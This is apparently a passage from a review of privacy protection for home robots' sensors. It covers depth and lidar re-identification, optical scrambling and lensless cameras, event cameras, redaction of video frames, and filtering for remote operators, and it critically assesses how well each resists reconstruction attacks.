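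A score of zero is suspicious for a yes-or-no question. Random guesses about glasses would be right about half the time, and the chance of 40 wrong guesses in a row is less than one in a trillion. The model most likely declined to answer or replied that it could not tell, and the researchers counted this as wrong. They do not explain in either paper how they scored such answers. The scores for generated pictures are also below chance, since random guesses about glasses would give an average of 16.7 per cent even if every answer about colour were wrong.

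The depth score therefore suggests that the model did not give definite answers, but it does not show that depth hides glasses. Frames can appear as a ridge on the face, and lenses may leave gaps in the image because they reflect the sensor's infrared light. Hair and eye colour cannot appear in a depth image, so glasses were the only one of the three tested features that depth could have revealed.

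The same problem affects the score of 0.0 per cent for 16×12 colour images. Dark or blond hair can change the colour of several pixels when a face is close. A fairer test would require an answer every time and compare the accuracy with that of always choosing the most common answer. It would also use an attacker trained on depth images, since in earlier studies attackers trained on pixelated images did far better than people or reconstruction software.

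### Recognizing people by shape and gait

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that depth may identify someone by their body shape or gait, but they exclude this from their threat model. The September tests have the same limit. But the owner of a home robot may care more about being identified than about having their hair colour exposed.

In the gait study, Wang and colleagues recorded 725 people with five kinds of sensor. They trained the software on 200 of them and tested it on the other 525. The software used one reference walk from each person to identify them in another walk, seen from a different angle. Random guessing would be right about 0.2 per cent of the time. The table shows how often the software's first choice was correct.

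| Sensor | Normal walk | With a backpack | In different clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 99.7% | 99.1% | 60.7% |
| Infrared camera | 99.7% | 99.0% | 78.8% |
| Depth camera | 95.1% | 91.0% | 70.3% |
| Lidar | 97.0% | 94.8% | 76.6% |
| Radar | 39.5% | 31.6% | 28.3% |

Depth was slightly worse than colour for recognising people when they wore the same clothes, and better when they changed. A robot records the same people over many days, so replacing its colour camera with a depth camera could make them easier to follow from one day to the next. An attacker would not need to train the software on the household, since it had not been trained on the people in the test.

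*ICPR 2026 Competition on Privacy-Preserving Person Re-Identification* (Delécluse, Wannous and Guimas, 2026) reports a contest to recognize people from overhead. Four cameras recorded 86 people walking on flat ground and over a stepladder. The best entry using only depth at test time ranked the right person first 98.9 per cent of the time, compared with 30.6 per cent for the median entry. The best entry matters more for privacy because a determined attacker can copy its method.

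In another part of the contest, entrants had to match colour video of a person with depth video. The best entry was right 99.8 per cent of the time, against a median of 8.8 per cent, so someone who has ordinary video of a visitor might be able to find the same person in a robot's depth recordings. Delécluse and colleagues conclude that depth is "privacy-enhancing, but not automatically privacy-guaranteeing". Each recorded passage took only about 15 seconds, so people presumably wore the same clothes on the way in and out. The fixed overhead cameras also had a more regular view than a robot would.

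In *Privacy-Preserving Person Re-Identification from Temporal Sequences with Transformer and Hungarian Optimization* (2026), the same researchers are less cautious, calling depth inherently privacy-preserving because it obscures faces. Yet their system is designed to recognize people as they enter and leave. It compares everyone who entered with everyone who left and chooses the pairings with the smallest total difference. An attacker could use the same approach in a home, where a few residents appear in most of the recordings.

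Recognizing residents may take very little data. In *Single Person Identification and Activity Estimation in a Room from Waist-Level Contours*, Enoki, Watanabe and Noguchi (2024) used a lidar that measures a single horizontal slice of the room at hip height. From ten seconds of walking, software told four men apart with 89.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. They randomly split segments of the same recordings between training and testing, which probably made the task easier than recognizing someone on another day.

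A robot vacuum's lidar sits much lower, which may help an attacker tell people apart. Enoki and colleagues cite a study that used several lidars at ankle height, where the scan captures each step, to distinguish 29 people with 98 per cent accuracy. Those lidars were fixed in place, whereas a vacuum moves and furniture often blocks its view.

Researchers do not agree on which sensors count as private. *A 2D-Lidar-Equipped Unmanned Robot-Based Approach for Indoor Human Activity Detection* treats both depth and colour cameras as a threat to privacy and recommends lidar instead, although the same team had previously used lidar to distinguish three people with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Enoki and colleagues also describe their lidar as capturing people's outlines without violating privacy.

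Depth and lidar data also show what people are doing. The software in the hip-height study distinguished walking, sitting, standing and opening a door with 97.9 per cent accuracy. *LiDAR-based Human Activity Recognition through Laplacian Spectral Analysis* (Sharifipour, Álvarez Casado et al., 2025) presents lidar as a privacy-preserving alternative to cameras for recognizing activities. This is reasonable if the aim is to hide faces, but not if someone wants to keep the activity private. *3D Human Pose and Shape Estimation from LiDAR Point Clouds* (Galaaoui, Valle et al., 2025) reviews methods that reconstruct a person's posture and body surface from lidar points. A detailed enough reconstruction could show that someone is pregnant or uses a walking frame.

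A robot can leave people out of its stored map, but it must keep the layout of the rooms to navigate. Removing colour would therefore not stop an attacker from recognizing a home by its map, as Xu and Ayday did.

Combining depth with colour may also make people easier to recognize. In the gait study, software correctly identified people in different clothes 61.0 per cent of the time using outlines from colour video, 70.3 per cent using depth, and 80.3 per cent using both. A 16×12 colour image shows far less than those outlines, but it may still reveal the colour of someone's hair or coat. The September tests did not measure whether this would help an attacker who already has the depth image.

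## Scrambling light before it reaches the sensor

Many depth cameras, and the Bonn system that shrinks colour images, briefly hold a readable picture before the protection takes effect. Some engineers have tried to prevent this by changing or omitting the lens, so that the light is already scrambled when it reaches the sensor. The protection then depends on whether an attacker can undo the scrambling.

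### How a camera mixes light

A well-focused lens gathers the light from each point in a scene into one small spot on the sensor. An out-of-focus lens spreads it over a wider disc. The pattern that a single point of light makes on the sensor is the camera's point spread function (PSF). Each pixel adds up the light from all the patterns that overlap it, which Lian, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Imaging for Privacy-Preserving Visual Sensing*, write as

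y = H·x + noise

Here *x* lists the brightness of each point in the scene, *y* lists the sensor's readings, and the matrix *H* gives the share of each point's light that reaches each pixel.

Suppose a scene has two points, with brightnesses of 80 and 20, and the sensor has two pixels. The optics send three-quarters of each point's light to its own pixel and one-quarter to the other, so the rows of *H* are (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75). The pixels read 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 20 = 65 and 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 20 = 35. The picture has lost half its contrast, but anyone who knows *H* can solve the two equations to recover 80 and 20.

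*H* is not hard to learn. If an attacker lights only the first point, with a brightness of 100, the pixels read 75 and 25, which gives the first column of the matrix. In many cameras the PSF is nearly the same across the picture, so one small lamp in a dark room may be enough.

If the optics instead split each point's light evenly, every entry in *H* is 0.5. Both pixels then read 50, as they would for any two points whose brightnesses add up to 100. The difference between the points can't be recovered, even by someone who knows *H*.

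Because of noise, even optics that mix the light imperfectly can destroy information. If the entries are 0.51 and 0.49, the pixels read 50.6 and 49.4. An attacker could still solve the equations, but the difference between the points has shrunk to a fiftieth, and restoring it multiplies the noise by 50.

Lian and colleagues describe this with singular values, which measure how strongly each independent pattern in the scene reaches the sensor. A pattern with singular value *s*, power *P* and noise variance σ² can carry at most

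½·log₂(1 + s²·P/σ²)

bits of information. In the two-point example, the relevant pattern is the difference between the points. If its power is 900 times the noise variance, it can carry 3.9 bits when *s* is 0.5, but only 0.2 bits when *s* is 0.02.

If a fixed optical system leaves enough information for its owner to reconstruct the scene, an attacker who knows *H* can reconstruct it too. Optics that permanently discard detail therefore suit a robot that never needs it, but they also prevent the owner from later recovering a sharp picture of a burglar.

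Blurring a picture in software has the same weakness. Mahloujifar and colleagues attacked common blurring programs by adjusting a guessed image over 5,000 steps until its blurred version matched the target. They then averaged 30 such attempts. The same kind of search had failed on their pixelated digits.

### Processing before digitization

In *The Need for Inherently Privacy-Preserving Vision in Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2023), Taras, Sünderhauf and colleagues at the University of Sydney and Queensland University of Technology argued that a robot's camera should never capture an image, and that even an attacker with full remote access should be unable to reconstruct one. They proposed moving some of the processing from the computer into the optics and analogue electronics, so that the signal is scrambled before it becomes digital. An intruder in the robot's software would then find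 only the scrambled signal.

In simulation, a single-pixel sensor produced a hash of each view, a compact code that a robot can compare with stored codes to recognize where it is. On an office floor, comparing hashes located the camera about as well as SIFT, a standard method that matches distinctive patches in ordinary images. The test covered only localization, so it does not show that the robot could find a chair or avoid a cable with the same sensor.

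The 2023 paper argued that reconstruction would be difficult, but did not include an attack. The researchers later tried to reconstruct the images and got nothing recognizable, according to the University of Sydney's *New privacy-preserving robotic cameras obscure images beyond human recognition* (2024). They also invited others to try. A failed attack by a system's own designers is weak evidence that the images can't be reconstructed, since pixelated faces also looked safe until other researchers trained software to recognize them.

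In *IoT and robotics: the need for privacy preserving cameras*, an undated article by the telecoms company Orange, Taras described a 30 by 30 centimetre prototype. It did not yet filter the light optically, so the complete camera existed only in simulation and no robot had navigated with it. Taras expected such cameras to cost more than ordinary ones and considered them unsuitable for driverless cars because they discard too much information.

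For the missing optical step, the researchers were considering a motorized mirror or a digital micromirror device, a chip covered in tiny tilting mirrors. This could create a new risk, because single-pixel cameras use changing patterns of light to build up ordinary pictures. With 1,024 suitable patterns, an attacker could in principle recover a 32×32 image of a motionless room. The camera would meet the standard of resisting full remote access only if software could not control its mirrors.

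### Lenses designed to blur

The simplest optical filter is a lens that is permanently out of focus. *Privacy Preserving Optics for Miniature Vision Sensors* (Pittaluga and Koppal) proposed using optics to filter sensitive detail out of the light, and demonstrated this on devices such as smartphones and webcams for applications including depth sensing and counting people. But *Learning Privacy-preserving Optics for Human Pose Estimation* (Hinojosa, Niebles and Arguello, 2021) showed that an attacker who knows the lens's point spread function (PSF) can sharpen a defocused picture enough to identify someone.

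Hinojosa and colleagues wanted a lens whose blur was harder to undo but still let software locate a person's joints. They described the lens surface as a sum of 350 Zernike polynomials, standard mathematical shapes that each produce one kind of lens error, such as defocus or astigmatism. A computer simulated the picture the lens would form and passed it to a neural network that located the joints. Training adjusted the lens and the network together, rewarding correct joint locations and large differences between the blurred picture and a sharp one.

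On a scale from 0 to 1, the network's average precision was 0.421 with a normal lens, 0.302 with the trained lens, 0.197 with simple defocus and 0.067 with 32×32-pixel images. The trained lens therefore preserved more useful information for the network than defocus or low resolution did, although the network still often failed to find people who were far away.

In the researchers' examples, sharpening with a known PSF worked poorly on pictures taken through the trained lens. But the lens is still a fixed *H*, so it protects only the details it pushes below the noise. The researchers also trained face-recognition software on the blurred pictures, which is a better test. The software did no better than guessing on one collection of faces but had more success on another.

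They built a laboratory version with a deformable mirror in place of the special lens. The mirror could produce only 15 of the 350 shapes, which limited the distortion, and they tested it on just 150 images. *PrivHAR*, by Hinojosa and other colleagues, applied the same approach to recognizing people's actions, again with simulations and hardware experiments. Neither system has guided a robot, but both could help one notice a fall without recording the person's face.

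### Measuring distance through a mask

For navigation, distance matters more than posture. *Learning Phase Mask for Privacy-Preserving Passive Depth Estimation* (Tasneem, Milione and colleagues, 2022) describes a camera with a phase mask in its aperture. The mask is a thin transparent plate whose surface height varies by up to 1.5 thousandths of a millimetre. It bends light so that the shape of an object's blur depends on its distance, and a neural network estimates depth from the blur.

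The researchers trained the mask against an attacker, a network that tries to identify faces through the mask. In each round, they first adjusted the mask and the depth network to improve the depth estimates and make faces harder to identify, then adjusted the attacker to work with the new mask. Once the mask's design was final, they retrained the attackers so that the results did not depend on an attacker trained only on earlier versions.

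About a tenth of the light in their model passed through the mask unchanged and could have carried a sharp image. They therefore focused the lens at 10 centimetres, which left everything in the intended range of 1 to 10 metres out of focus. This blur hides less of a face when a robot drives up to someone. Calculated from the camera's dimensions, it is about half as wide as a face at 1 metre, but only a sixth as wide at 40 centimetres.

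With a conventional sharp camera, software identified 80.1 per cent of faces. In simulations with 64×64-pixel sensors, this fell to 21.7 per cent with simple defocus and 20.5 per cent with the trained mask, so the mask's main benefit was better depth estimation. The final design, which had only 16×16 pixels, reduced face identification to 5.3 per cent.

Tasneem and colleagues made the mask and fitted it to a real camera. To test privacy, they photographed 20 people and used software to judge whether pairs of pictures showed the same person. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the software rates a random matching pair as more similar than a random non-matching pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect performance gives 1. The best-performing software scored 0.59 with the mask and 0.89 with a conventional camera.

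However, the prototype used a high-resolution sensor and then shrank the blurred pictures to 16×16 pixels. An intruder who copied the sensor's readings before the shrinking would get many more pixels than the attackers in the test had. Even from the small images, a neural network in the simulations recovered hair colour and skin tone, although it got the eyes, nose and lips wrong.

The prototype's depth accuracy was 83.7 per cent. This score usually means the share of pixels whose estimated distance is within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance, so for a wall 1 metre away, any estimate from 80 centimetres to 1.25 metres would count as correct. The depth maps were also too smooth to show fine detail. They may be good enough for a robot to detect a sofa ahead, but they are far less precise than those from the depth sensors that many robots already carry. The researchers did not test the camera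 on a robot.

### Cameras without a lens

A patterned mask can also replace the camera's lens. Each point in the scene then casts a shadow of the pattern across much of the sensor, and the overlapping shadows look like fog to a person. In *Privacy-Preserving Action Recognition using Coded Aperture Videos*, Wang, Vineet and colleagues (2019) recognized actions without reconstructing a picture, by measuring how the recorded image shifted, turned or changed size between frames. They built a prototype, but its results on real video were mixed.

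The scrambling pattern can serve as a secret key. *Key-Nets* (2020) describes scrambling the light with a 3D-printed bundle of optical fibres and altering a neural network so that it works only on pictures scrambled by that bundle. The method resembles the Hill cipher, which encrypts a message by multiplying it by a secret matrix. An attacker with enough pairs of original and encrypted messages can solve for the matrix. *Key-Nets* argues that the cipher's known weaknesses pose no practical risk to a camera. This seems optimistic for a home robot, because an intruder may have ordinary photographs of the same rooms to compare with the scrambled ones. The complete system was tested only in simulation.

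*Privacy-Enhancing Optical Embeddings for Lensless Classification* (Bezzam, Vetterli and Simeoni, 2022) uses a $20 liquid-crystal display as a changeable mask in front of a Raspberry Pi camera sensor. The whole setup costs about $105. Software sets how much light passes through each pixel of the display, and training finds a pattern that suits a particular task.

In simulations with only 12 sensor pixels, software identified 91.7 per cent of handwritten digits with the trained mask and 22.5 per cent with an ordinary lens. But when software sorted everyday photographs into ten categories using 27×36 colour pixels, it was 63.0 per cent accurate with the mask and 86.8 per cent accurate with a lens. When digits were off-centre, accuracy fell by 30 per cent with the mask and 12 per cent with a lens. That would be a disadvantage on a moving robot, where few objects stay in the middle of the view.

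Training a mask for a task can also make a tiny image more revealing. Software given 12 pixels classified people's gender correctly 80.7 per cent of the time with the trained mask and 71.1 per cent with a lens, because the mask concentrated the relevant information into those few pixels. Bezzam and colleagues note that they still need to test attacks that infer traits such as age or ethnicity instead of reconstructing the face.

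In reconstruction tests, an attacker who knew the point spread function (PSF) could rebuild recognizable faces from 384×512 readings, but not from 24×32 readings. With the wrong PSF, the results looked like noise at every resolution. A stronger attacker could instead collect known pictures paired with their scrambled readings and train a network to turn readings back into pictures. The table shows how closely pictures rebuilt from 24×32 readings matched the originals, measured by SSIM, a similarity score in which 1 means identical. In the earlier test, a face was recognizable at a score of 0.52.

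| Training pairs | One fixed mask | 10 masks | 100 masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| 100,000 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

Low resolution stopped an attacker who knew the camera's point spread function, but not one who had 10,000 training pairs when the mask was fixed. Changing the mask made the attack harder, but its scores were still rising at 100,000 pairs. Changing masks also makes the camera less convenient, because each mask needs its own trained classifier. The attacks used simulated readings, and the researchers tested image classification, not robot navigation.

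### A different key for each frame

Lian and colleagues took the changing mask further with a method they call conditional imaging, which gives every frame a different random blur. The blur comes from a spatial light modulator, a small display that delays light by different amounts at different points. The pattern of delays combines 36 Zernike polynomials in random proportions. These proportions are the key, which the system encrypts and sends separately from the picture. Someone with both can calculate the PSF and reconstruct the scene.

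The blur must be wide enough to hide private features but narrow enough for the key holder to recover them. If *w* is the width of the PSF, the researchers express this as

γ·d ≤ w ≤ √(Λ/I)

where *d* is the size of the feature to hide and *I* is the information needed for reconstruction. The factors γ and Λ account for things like the shape of the blur, the size of the sensor and the noise.

This range could disappear as a robot approaches someone. In an image 384 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, a mouth 5 centimetres wide covers about 17 pixels at 1 metre and 33 at 50 centimetres. If γ were 1 and the upper limit were 25 pixels, a suitable blur would exist at 1 metre but not at 50 centimetres. A robot might have to widen the blur beyond that limit as it got closer, and nobody could then fully reconstruct those frames.

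The researchers built the system on a laboratory bench and used it to photograph projected pictures of faces. Attacks using programs that estimated the scene and the blur together produced poor pictures, and a key from another frame did not work either. In simulated scenes, the researchers also tried to read the PSF from a point of light, as an attacker might do with a lamp. A faint point was hard to separate from its background, while a bright one drowned out the rest of the scene.

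The most successful attacker trained on 10,304 pairs of scrambled and clear pictures from the same camera. Its reconstructions had roughly five times the squared error of those made with the key. The researchers also tested whether face-verification software could still identify people from reconstructions, using five pictures each of 20 people. The software's AUC was 0.91 on reconstructions made with the key, compared with 1.00 on clear pictures.

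Without the key, the best AUC was 0.67. This figure covers only reconstructions in which software could detect a face, so it reflects the attacker's most successful cases rather than all the camera's frames. The detector failed entirely on scrambled frames that had not been reconstructed. Still, 0.67 is better than guessing, and an attacker trying to tell four residents apart could combine weak evidence from many frames.

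A robot standing still would record the same room through one random blur after another. Astronomers combine differently blurred pictures of the same object to recover a sharper one, even when they do not know the blur in each. The published attacks worked on single frames, so they do not show how well conditional imaging would resist this approach.

Because the original images can be recovered, people have to trust whoever holds the key. Lian and colleagues give the example of a host who wants evidence of damage to a rented home and a guest who wants privacy. If the host has the keys, the guest has to trust the host not to misuse them. If the robot's maker has them, its employees could open years of stored recordings, and a court could order the company to do so. No one can recover detail that a camera permanently discards.

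Unlike ordinary encryption, this method prevents the sensor from ever recording a clear picture. But a computer still has to choose the random pattern and send it to the modulator. An intruder who controls that computer could copy the keys or turn the scrambling off, as the researchers did when they needed clear reference pictures. To prevent this, a secure version would need separate hardware to generate the patterns.

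If the robot needs clear pictures to navigate, it must have the keys on board, where an intruder might find them. Otherwise, its software has to work on the scrambled frames. Lian and colleagues report that this is possible for rough tasks such as counting people, but they did not test obstacle avoidance or use the camera on a robot.

### Cameras that record only changes

An event camera does not scramble light. Its pixels work independently, and each reports an event only when the brightness *I* at that point has changed enough since its last report:

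|log I(t) − log I(t₀)| ≥ C

An event consists of a pixel's position, the time, and whether the brightness at that pixel rose or fell. A stationary event camera facing a motionless scene records little except noise. When the camera is on a moving robot, the edges of furniture, faces and printed letters pass across the pixels and trigger events.

Adding up the events can recover much of the picture. If the threshold *C* is 0.2 and the brightness at a pixel halves, its natural logarithm falls by 0.69, which triggers three events. An attacker who adds three steps of 0.2 estimates a drop of 45 per cent, close to the true 50. Neural networks improve the reconstruction by using what they have learned about how real scenes look.

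Networks that reconstruct images from event data have challenged researchers' earlier view that such data is private by design, according to the review *Event-based Solutions for Human-centered Applications* (2025). In an example from *Event Encryption* (2023), the raw events showed more of a person's face than an underexposed photograph of the same scene, and the reconstructed picture was clearer still. *Generative Anonymization in Event Streams* (2026) also says that current networks can recover high-quality images from raw events.

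The quality of a reconstructed face depends on the recording. *EventFace* (2026) reconstructed faces from 200 milliseconds of events and got noisy, blurred pictures with unstable contrast, but a robot usually watches a person for much longer. The paper also presents software that recognizes faces directly from events, so an attacker may not need a good picture to identify someone.

Most proposed defences alter the events after the camera has recorded them. *Event Encryption* hides them from anyone without the key, and *Generative Anonymization in Event Streams* replaces people's identities with artificial ones. *Person Re-Identification without Identification via Event Anonymization* (2023) distorts the events so that reconstruction works badly but software can still recognize the same person in different recordings. That may hide what residents look like, but by design it still allows them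 to be followed around the home. An intruder who gets the raw events before they are altered can avoid all three defences.

Event cameras are already on sale, and researchers have flown drones that use them to dodge fast-moving objects. Those drones used unprotected event data, so the flights don't show that the sensor can guide a robot while protecting privacy.

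## Hiding sensitive content after capture

Redaction software finds faces, screens and documents in recorded video and covers them before anyone else receives the footage. It works with the cameras that robots already carry and leaves most of the picture untouched, but anything it misses remains fully visible.

### From detection to deletion

Redaction starts with a detector, usually a neural network, that marks where the private things are. Mahloujifar and colleagues write the marked area as a mask *M*, which has a 1 for every private pixel and a 0 for every other pixel. If *X* is the original picture and *C* is the cover, the redacted picture is

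Y = X·(1 − M) + C·M

where the software multiplies pixel by pixel. The cover can be solid black, a blurred copy of the original, or something a network has drawn. The robot then passes *Y* on and deletes *X*.

Each step can fail separately. If the detector misses a letter, *M* is 0 there and the image is sent with the letter unchanged. If the mask is slightly too small, the last digits of a card number may remain visible. Deletion fails if a copy of the original remains in an error log.

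### What each cover leaves behind

| Cover | What an attacker might recover from the covered area | What the recipient sees |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Much of the original detail | Soft shapes and colours |
| Coarse pixelation | The average colour of each block | Large squares |
| Solid mask | Nothing | A black or grey patch |
| Inpainting | Nothing, if the network works only from the surroundings | Invented background |
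| Synthetic replacement | Pose and expression, and possibly traces of identity | An invented face or person |

Blurring is the most common way to hide sensitive content, but it protected privacy the least of the four methods that Mahloujifar and colleagues tested. They showed with an attack that software can partly undo it. Pixelation discards the differences between pixels within each block. A variant called DP-Pix also adds random noise to each block.

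A solid mask removes everything beneath it, but the rest of the image may still identify the person. Mahloujifar and colleagues give the example of a footballer whose shirt number is still visible when the face is hidden. In a home, a dressing gown or the side of the bed someone sleeps on could be just as revealing.

Inpainting replaces removed content with plausible background, so the recipient may not notice that anything is missing. This could be dangerous if the robot navigated using the altered image, which might show empty floor where someone is standing.

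Replacing a face with a synthetic one helps when the recipient needs to see where someone is looking or whether they are smiling. However, the network generates the new face from the original, so traces of identity may carry over. *HYDRO* (2026) adds a little noise to the new face to destroy these traces, then uses a diffusion model to restore the picture quality. *Secure and reversible face anonymization with diffusion models* (Labarbarie, Itier and Puech, 2025) makes the change reversible, so that anyone with a secret key can recover the original face. Neither approach would stop the gait analysis that matched many of Chen and colleagues' anonymized videos.

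### The arithmetic of missed faces

If a detector finds a face in 99 per cent of frames and its misses are independent, the probability that it leaves the face uncovered at least once in 100 frames is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. At ten frames per second, 100 frames cover ten seconds of video. To reduce the probability to 1 per cent over the same period, the detector would have to find the face in 99.99 per cent of frames.

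In real video, misses tend to come in runs because neighbouring frames look alike. If a door frame hides half of someone's face, the detector may miss it for a whole second. Suppose the 100 frames form ten groups of ten, and the detector either finds the face in every frame of a group or misses it in all ten. The chance of missing at least one group is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent, but each missed group exposes ten frames. If the detector finds the face in either all 100 frames or none, the chance of a miss falls to 1 per cent, but a miss exposes the whole recording. The average number of exposed frames is one in every case.

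If a single clear frame is enough to identify someone, misses in consecutive frames are better for privacy than the same number of scattered misses, because fewer recordings contain a clear frame. But they are worse for anyone the detector regularly fails to recognize, perhaps because the robot's camera sees them from ankle height. An average detection rate of 99 per cent could mean that one person in a hundred is always visible, and if that person lives in the home, the robot will expose them every day.

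Tracking can fill short gaps in detection. If the detector finds a face in the first and third frames, the software can cover the same area in the second, although it has to hold the second frame until the third arrives. Tracking doesn't help when a robot comes around a corner and the detector misses the face from the start.

### A privacy rule with a probability

*Real-Time Privacy Preservation for Robot Visual Perception* describes PCVS, short for privacy-constrained video streaming, which calculates a lower limit on the chance that every frame so far has obeyed the user's privacy rule. The user writes the rule in logical notation, for example

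□ (person → ¬face)

The square means "always", the arrow means "implies" and ¬ means "not", so the formula means that no face may be visible whenever a person is in the picture. Choi and colleagues used a stricter rule for a robot working in a private home, which hid all laptops, medication and people.

The example rule above applies only to camera frames that contain a person, so a face in a framed photograph could stay visible if the software did not count the photograph as a person. The simpler rule □ ¬face would prevent this by prohibiting visible faces in every frame.

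For each frame, a detector gives its confidence that each listed object is present. Neural networks are often overconfident, so the researchers adjust these confidences using conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares new results with past errors. They run the detector on labelled calibration pictures and score the error on each as one minus the detector's confidence in the correct label. If the detector is 90 per cent confident about a new object, the software calculates the share of calibration scores below 0.9. If 950 out of 1,000 scores are below 0.9, the lower limit on the probability of a correct detection is 0.95. When confidence is 50 per cent or less, the software calculates a limit for the object's absence instead.

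The software combines these limits into one limit for the whole frame and multiplies it by the limit for all earlier frames. In the researchers' example, an earlier limit of 0.8 multiplied by a new frame's limit of 0.7 gives 0.56. If the result is below the user's threshold, the software blurs or blacks out objects and recalculates.

Multiplying the limits for each frame gives a low total for a long video. With a limit of 0.999 for every frame, the total falls below 0.80 after 224 frames, or 16 seconds at 14 frames per second. Covering more objects in later frames cannot raise the total, because no frame can multiply it by more than 1. If misses tend to occur in consecutive frames, the true chance of a video with no misses is usually higher than this product.

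The calculation also assumes that the calibration pictures are typical of what the robot will see. A dim hallway filmed from near the floor may not resemble them. Even when the assumption holds, conformal prediction's guarantee is an average over many pictures, so some residents may get less protection than others. The limit does not account for an attacker who reverses the blur.

Choi and colleagues tested PCVS on artificial videos of 10 to 200 frames, made by inserting photographs of people among unrelated pictures. It concealed 97 per cent of the private objects on average, 94 per cent in tests with increasingly complex rules, and more than 80 per cent on pictures from car cameras. If the software independently covers each private object with a probability of 97 per cent, it has only a 74 per cent chance of covering all ten in a video that contains ten. Because the pictures were unrelated,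 the tests also provide little evidence about how often the software would miss an object in several consecutive frames of continuous video.

In the private home, the lower limit for the whole operation was 0.81, which allows up to a 19 per cent chance that at least one frame broke the rule. For a wheeled robot performing five driving tasks, it was 0.84. That robot behaved the same with and without PCVS, and it still stopped for pedestrians whose faces the software had covered. Most of each pedestrian remained visible, so this does not show that a robot would do as well if the software covered whole people. In the tests with complex rules, the detector got worse at finding other objects once a rule listed five or more types, because the covers began to hide nearby objects.

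PCVS took 159 milliseconds on average to check a 1600×900 frame for one type of object on a server processor, or 69 milliseconds on a graphics processor. The time grows with the number of types, so checking for the three in the household rule would take about 480 or 210 milliseconds. A robot moving at half a metre per second would travel 24 or 10 centimetres in that time. The delay matters less if the robot steers by the original frames and sends only the redacted ones elsewhere.

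### Removing people before mapping

Some robots send their pictures to a nearby server, which builds the map. For these systems, *Privacy-Preserved Visual Simultaneous Localization and Mapping Based on a Dual-Component Approach* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines redaction with a disguised map. A detector finds people and vehicles, and the software blanks them out. A second network predicts how outlines might continue across each gap, then fills in the colours. ORB-SLAM3, the successor to ORB-SLAM2, builds a map from the altered pictures. Finally, the software replaces each point in the map with a line through it in a random direction, so the original point could be anywhere along the line.

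The researchers chose inpainting because SLAM needs texture to follow. ORB-SLAM3 tracked the camera's path more accurately with inpainting than with solid masks or noise, and the extra processing increased the running time only slightly.

The detector found 87.8 per cent of the labelled objects in a collection of street scenes. If its misses were independent from frame to frame, an object in view for ten frames would have a 73 per cent chance of appearing uncovered at least once.

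Yang and colleagues tested privacy by running a detector on the altered pictures and counting how many of the objects detected in the originals it could still detect. Inpainting scored better on this test than added noise in every recording, and better than solid masks in most. But the count leaves out objects that the detector missed in the originals, which remain visible in the altered pictures. It also treats a "person" detected in a plain grey patch as a privacy failure, although the patch contains no information about the person.

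The researchers also attacked the disguised map with a program that estimates each point from the lines around it. In the recording where the attack did best, the estimated points were on average 0.58 metres from the true ones, but they could still show the general shape of the scene. All the recordings came from streets, where the points are widely scattered, and the researchers say this scatter made the attack harder. If the server builds the map, it has the original points before it converts them to lines.

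The system has not been tried on an indoor robot. In a home, its detector would have to find letters, screens and medicine instead of buses and trucks.

### Filtering what a remote operator sees

A household may need a remote operator precisely because the robot cannot recognize an object, in which case its software may not know that the object is private either. Butler, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *The Privacy-Utility Tradeoff for Remotely Teleoperated Robots*, therefore filtered the whole picture without trying to detect private things. They compared four filters:

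- a blur just wide enough to make most text in their pictures unreadable
- an edge filter that left only outlines
- a superpixel filter, which groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour and gives each group its average colour
- the superpixel filter with its hues rotated by 180 degrees, so that red becomes cyan, for example

Forty-seven volunteers rated how worried they would be if an operator saw each of nine household objects, including a credit card, a pregnancy test and underwear. For every object, superpixels with changed colours caused significantly less concern than the blur or the edge filter. The colour change helps disguise familiar brands, but rotating the hues another 180 degrees undoes it, so the lasting protection comes from averaging the colours within each superpixel.

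When asked whether they would show operators clearer pictures to improve the robot's work, 59 per cent of respondents said yes with conditions, such as keeping particular objects or rooms hidden. Another 19 per cent agreed unconditionally, and 16 per cent refused.

The researchers then had 18 people operate a PR2, a two-armed research robot, from behind a barrier. The operators had four minutes to put three objects from a table into a box. Each person used a clear view, an obscured view and a view showing only a plain box around each object. The obscured view combined superpixels and changed colours with a colourless three-dimensional picture of the objects, and it blacked out anything within a set distance of the camera.

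Operators moved about as many objects with the obscured view as with the clear one. On five-point scales, they rated the obscured view 0.67 points harder to use but 2.06 points better for privacy. They found the plain boxes difficult at first but improved greatly with practice. With only 18 people and three objects each, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss of performance. It also did not measure how often operators knocked things over, which matters when a robot handles breakable objects.

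After moving the objects, the operators answered questions about what had been on the table. They then used the robot to find out as much as they could, bringing labels closer to the camera, pushing objects around to see the other side, and testing whether things were soft enough to be fabric. This doubled their scores with the clear view, but the improvement with the other two views was not statistically significant.

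Remote operators now control robots in people's homes. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites an assessment that 1X's Neo still needs a remote operator for most tasks. In San Francisco, Tau Robotics sells a cleaning service that uses remotely piloted humanoids, and it uses the data to train robots to work more independently. The company had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026).

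1X has promised to blur people, but Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* describes this only as a potential feature. According to the article, 1X's chief executive describes privacy as a sliding scale, where owners who share more data get a better robot. Published measurements of how often such blurring misses someone or how much it hampers the operator are hard to find.

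1X's *NEO* robot has two 8.85-megapixel cameras that record 90 frames per second, according to its product page. At that rate, a detector that missed 1 per cent of faces, independently in each frame, would have a 63 per cent chance of exposing a face at least once in just over a second. In practice, misses would mostly occur in consecutive frames because the frames are so closely spaced. Blurring people would also leave their papers readable. In an earlier survey of 50 people by Butler and colleagues, respondents were more concerned about financial and identity information than about personal habits.

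### The readable picture in memory

The main objection to redaction is that an intruder who controls the robot can copy the original image from the buffer before the software redacts it.

A robot could shorten the time that original images are exposed by doing all the processing on board and deleting each original promptly. At 14 frames per second, an intruder with access to such a robot for an hour could copy about 50,000 frames, while a server that stored an hour of video a day would hold about 1.5 million after a month.

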